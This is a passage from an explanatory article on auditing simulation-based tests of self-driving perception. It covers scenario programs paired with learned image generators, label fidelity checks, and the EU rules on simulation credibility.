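An engineer can also combine the two approaches by having the scenario program choose the objects, their positions and the weather, and a learned model draw the image. *NeuralSRender*, which redraws videos from CARLA, works in a similar way. Large driving world models, which generate video of traffic, accept comparable instructions. For example, Wayve's GAIA-2, released in 2025, takes the car's own motion, the positions of other road users, the road layout and conditions such as weather. Verifiers can't yet handle models this large, and Akinwande and colleagues' proofs concern a far smaller one. But they cite 2026 work in which failures found in a world model also occurred in a real system, so such models can help engineers find problems even without a proof.

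When a scenario program is combined with a learned generator, the auditor can still read which scenes are included, count how often each kind appears and compare two versions of the scenario line by line, because none of this depends on how the images are produced. The accuracy of the labels, however, depends on whether the generator draws what the program specifies. If it leaves out a distant car, the label still contains a box for that car, and the detector is penalized for missing it. If it adds a car, the detector may find it correctly and still be penalized.

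The auditor therefore has to measure how well the images follow the scenes. One method is to run a detector other than the one under test and compare its boxes with the positions in the program. Because that detector also makes mistakes, it needs a baseline. Suppose it finds 96 per cent of the cars in ordinary CARLA images and 90 per cent after a learned model has redrawn the same scenes. On balance, it now fails to find another 6 cars in every 100, because they are absent, in the wrong place or harder to recognise. A person has to check which, because an absent or misplaced car makes the label wrong, while a car that is only harder to recognise is a fair test.

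The auditor should check distance separately, because the adapted Flux model had trouble with 10 metres. A model that receives exact positions or a depth for every pixel should do better than one that receives words, but the auditor should still ask for measurements. In video, the separate detector should also track each car from frame to frame, since a car that vanishes for half a second could cause a crash in a closed loop.

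When the simulator can draw the same scene under the same conditions, the engineer can compare its image directly with the generator's. Akinwande and colleagues did this with frames kept out of training, and their model reproduced them more faithfully than older generators with up to 130 times as many parameters. A score for the whole image does not replace the check on individual objects.

### What regulators ask of simulation evidence

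Mozumder and colleagues point out that developers of critical systems, such as aircraft and medical devices, have to trace each test back to the requirement it supports. In the Scenic program, an engineer can link the range of gaps and the condition on lanes to the matching words in the requirement. The prompt for Flux consists of those words, so it can be traced directly to the requirement. The link from the requirement to a particular image is weaker, because almost a fifth of the road images did not seem to meet their preconditions.

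The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of automated driving systems, lets manufacturers use simulation as evidence if they show that the whole chain of simulation tools is credible. The regulation lists five properties to assess: what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce the target data, whether their data and algorithms are sound, what training and experience their users need, and whether they suit the intended purpose. Manufacturers must also document changes between releases of the tools.

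A readable scenario program helps with documentation, but to show that the tools are accurate, the manufacturer has to compare simulated results with physical tests, whether a conventional renderer or a learned model produces the images. A retrained generator and an updated simulator are both new releases, so the manufacturer has to check whether the earlier validation still applies. If a scenario program supplies the scenes, the manufacturer can render the same scenes with the old and new versions and compare the perception network's results scene by scene. With only a text prompt, the scenes may change along with the images, which limits the comparison to overall results.
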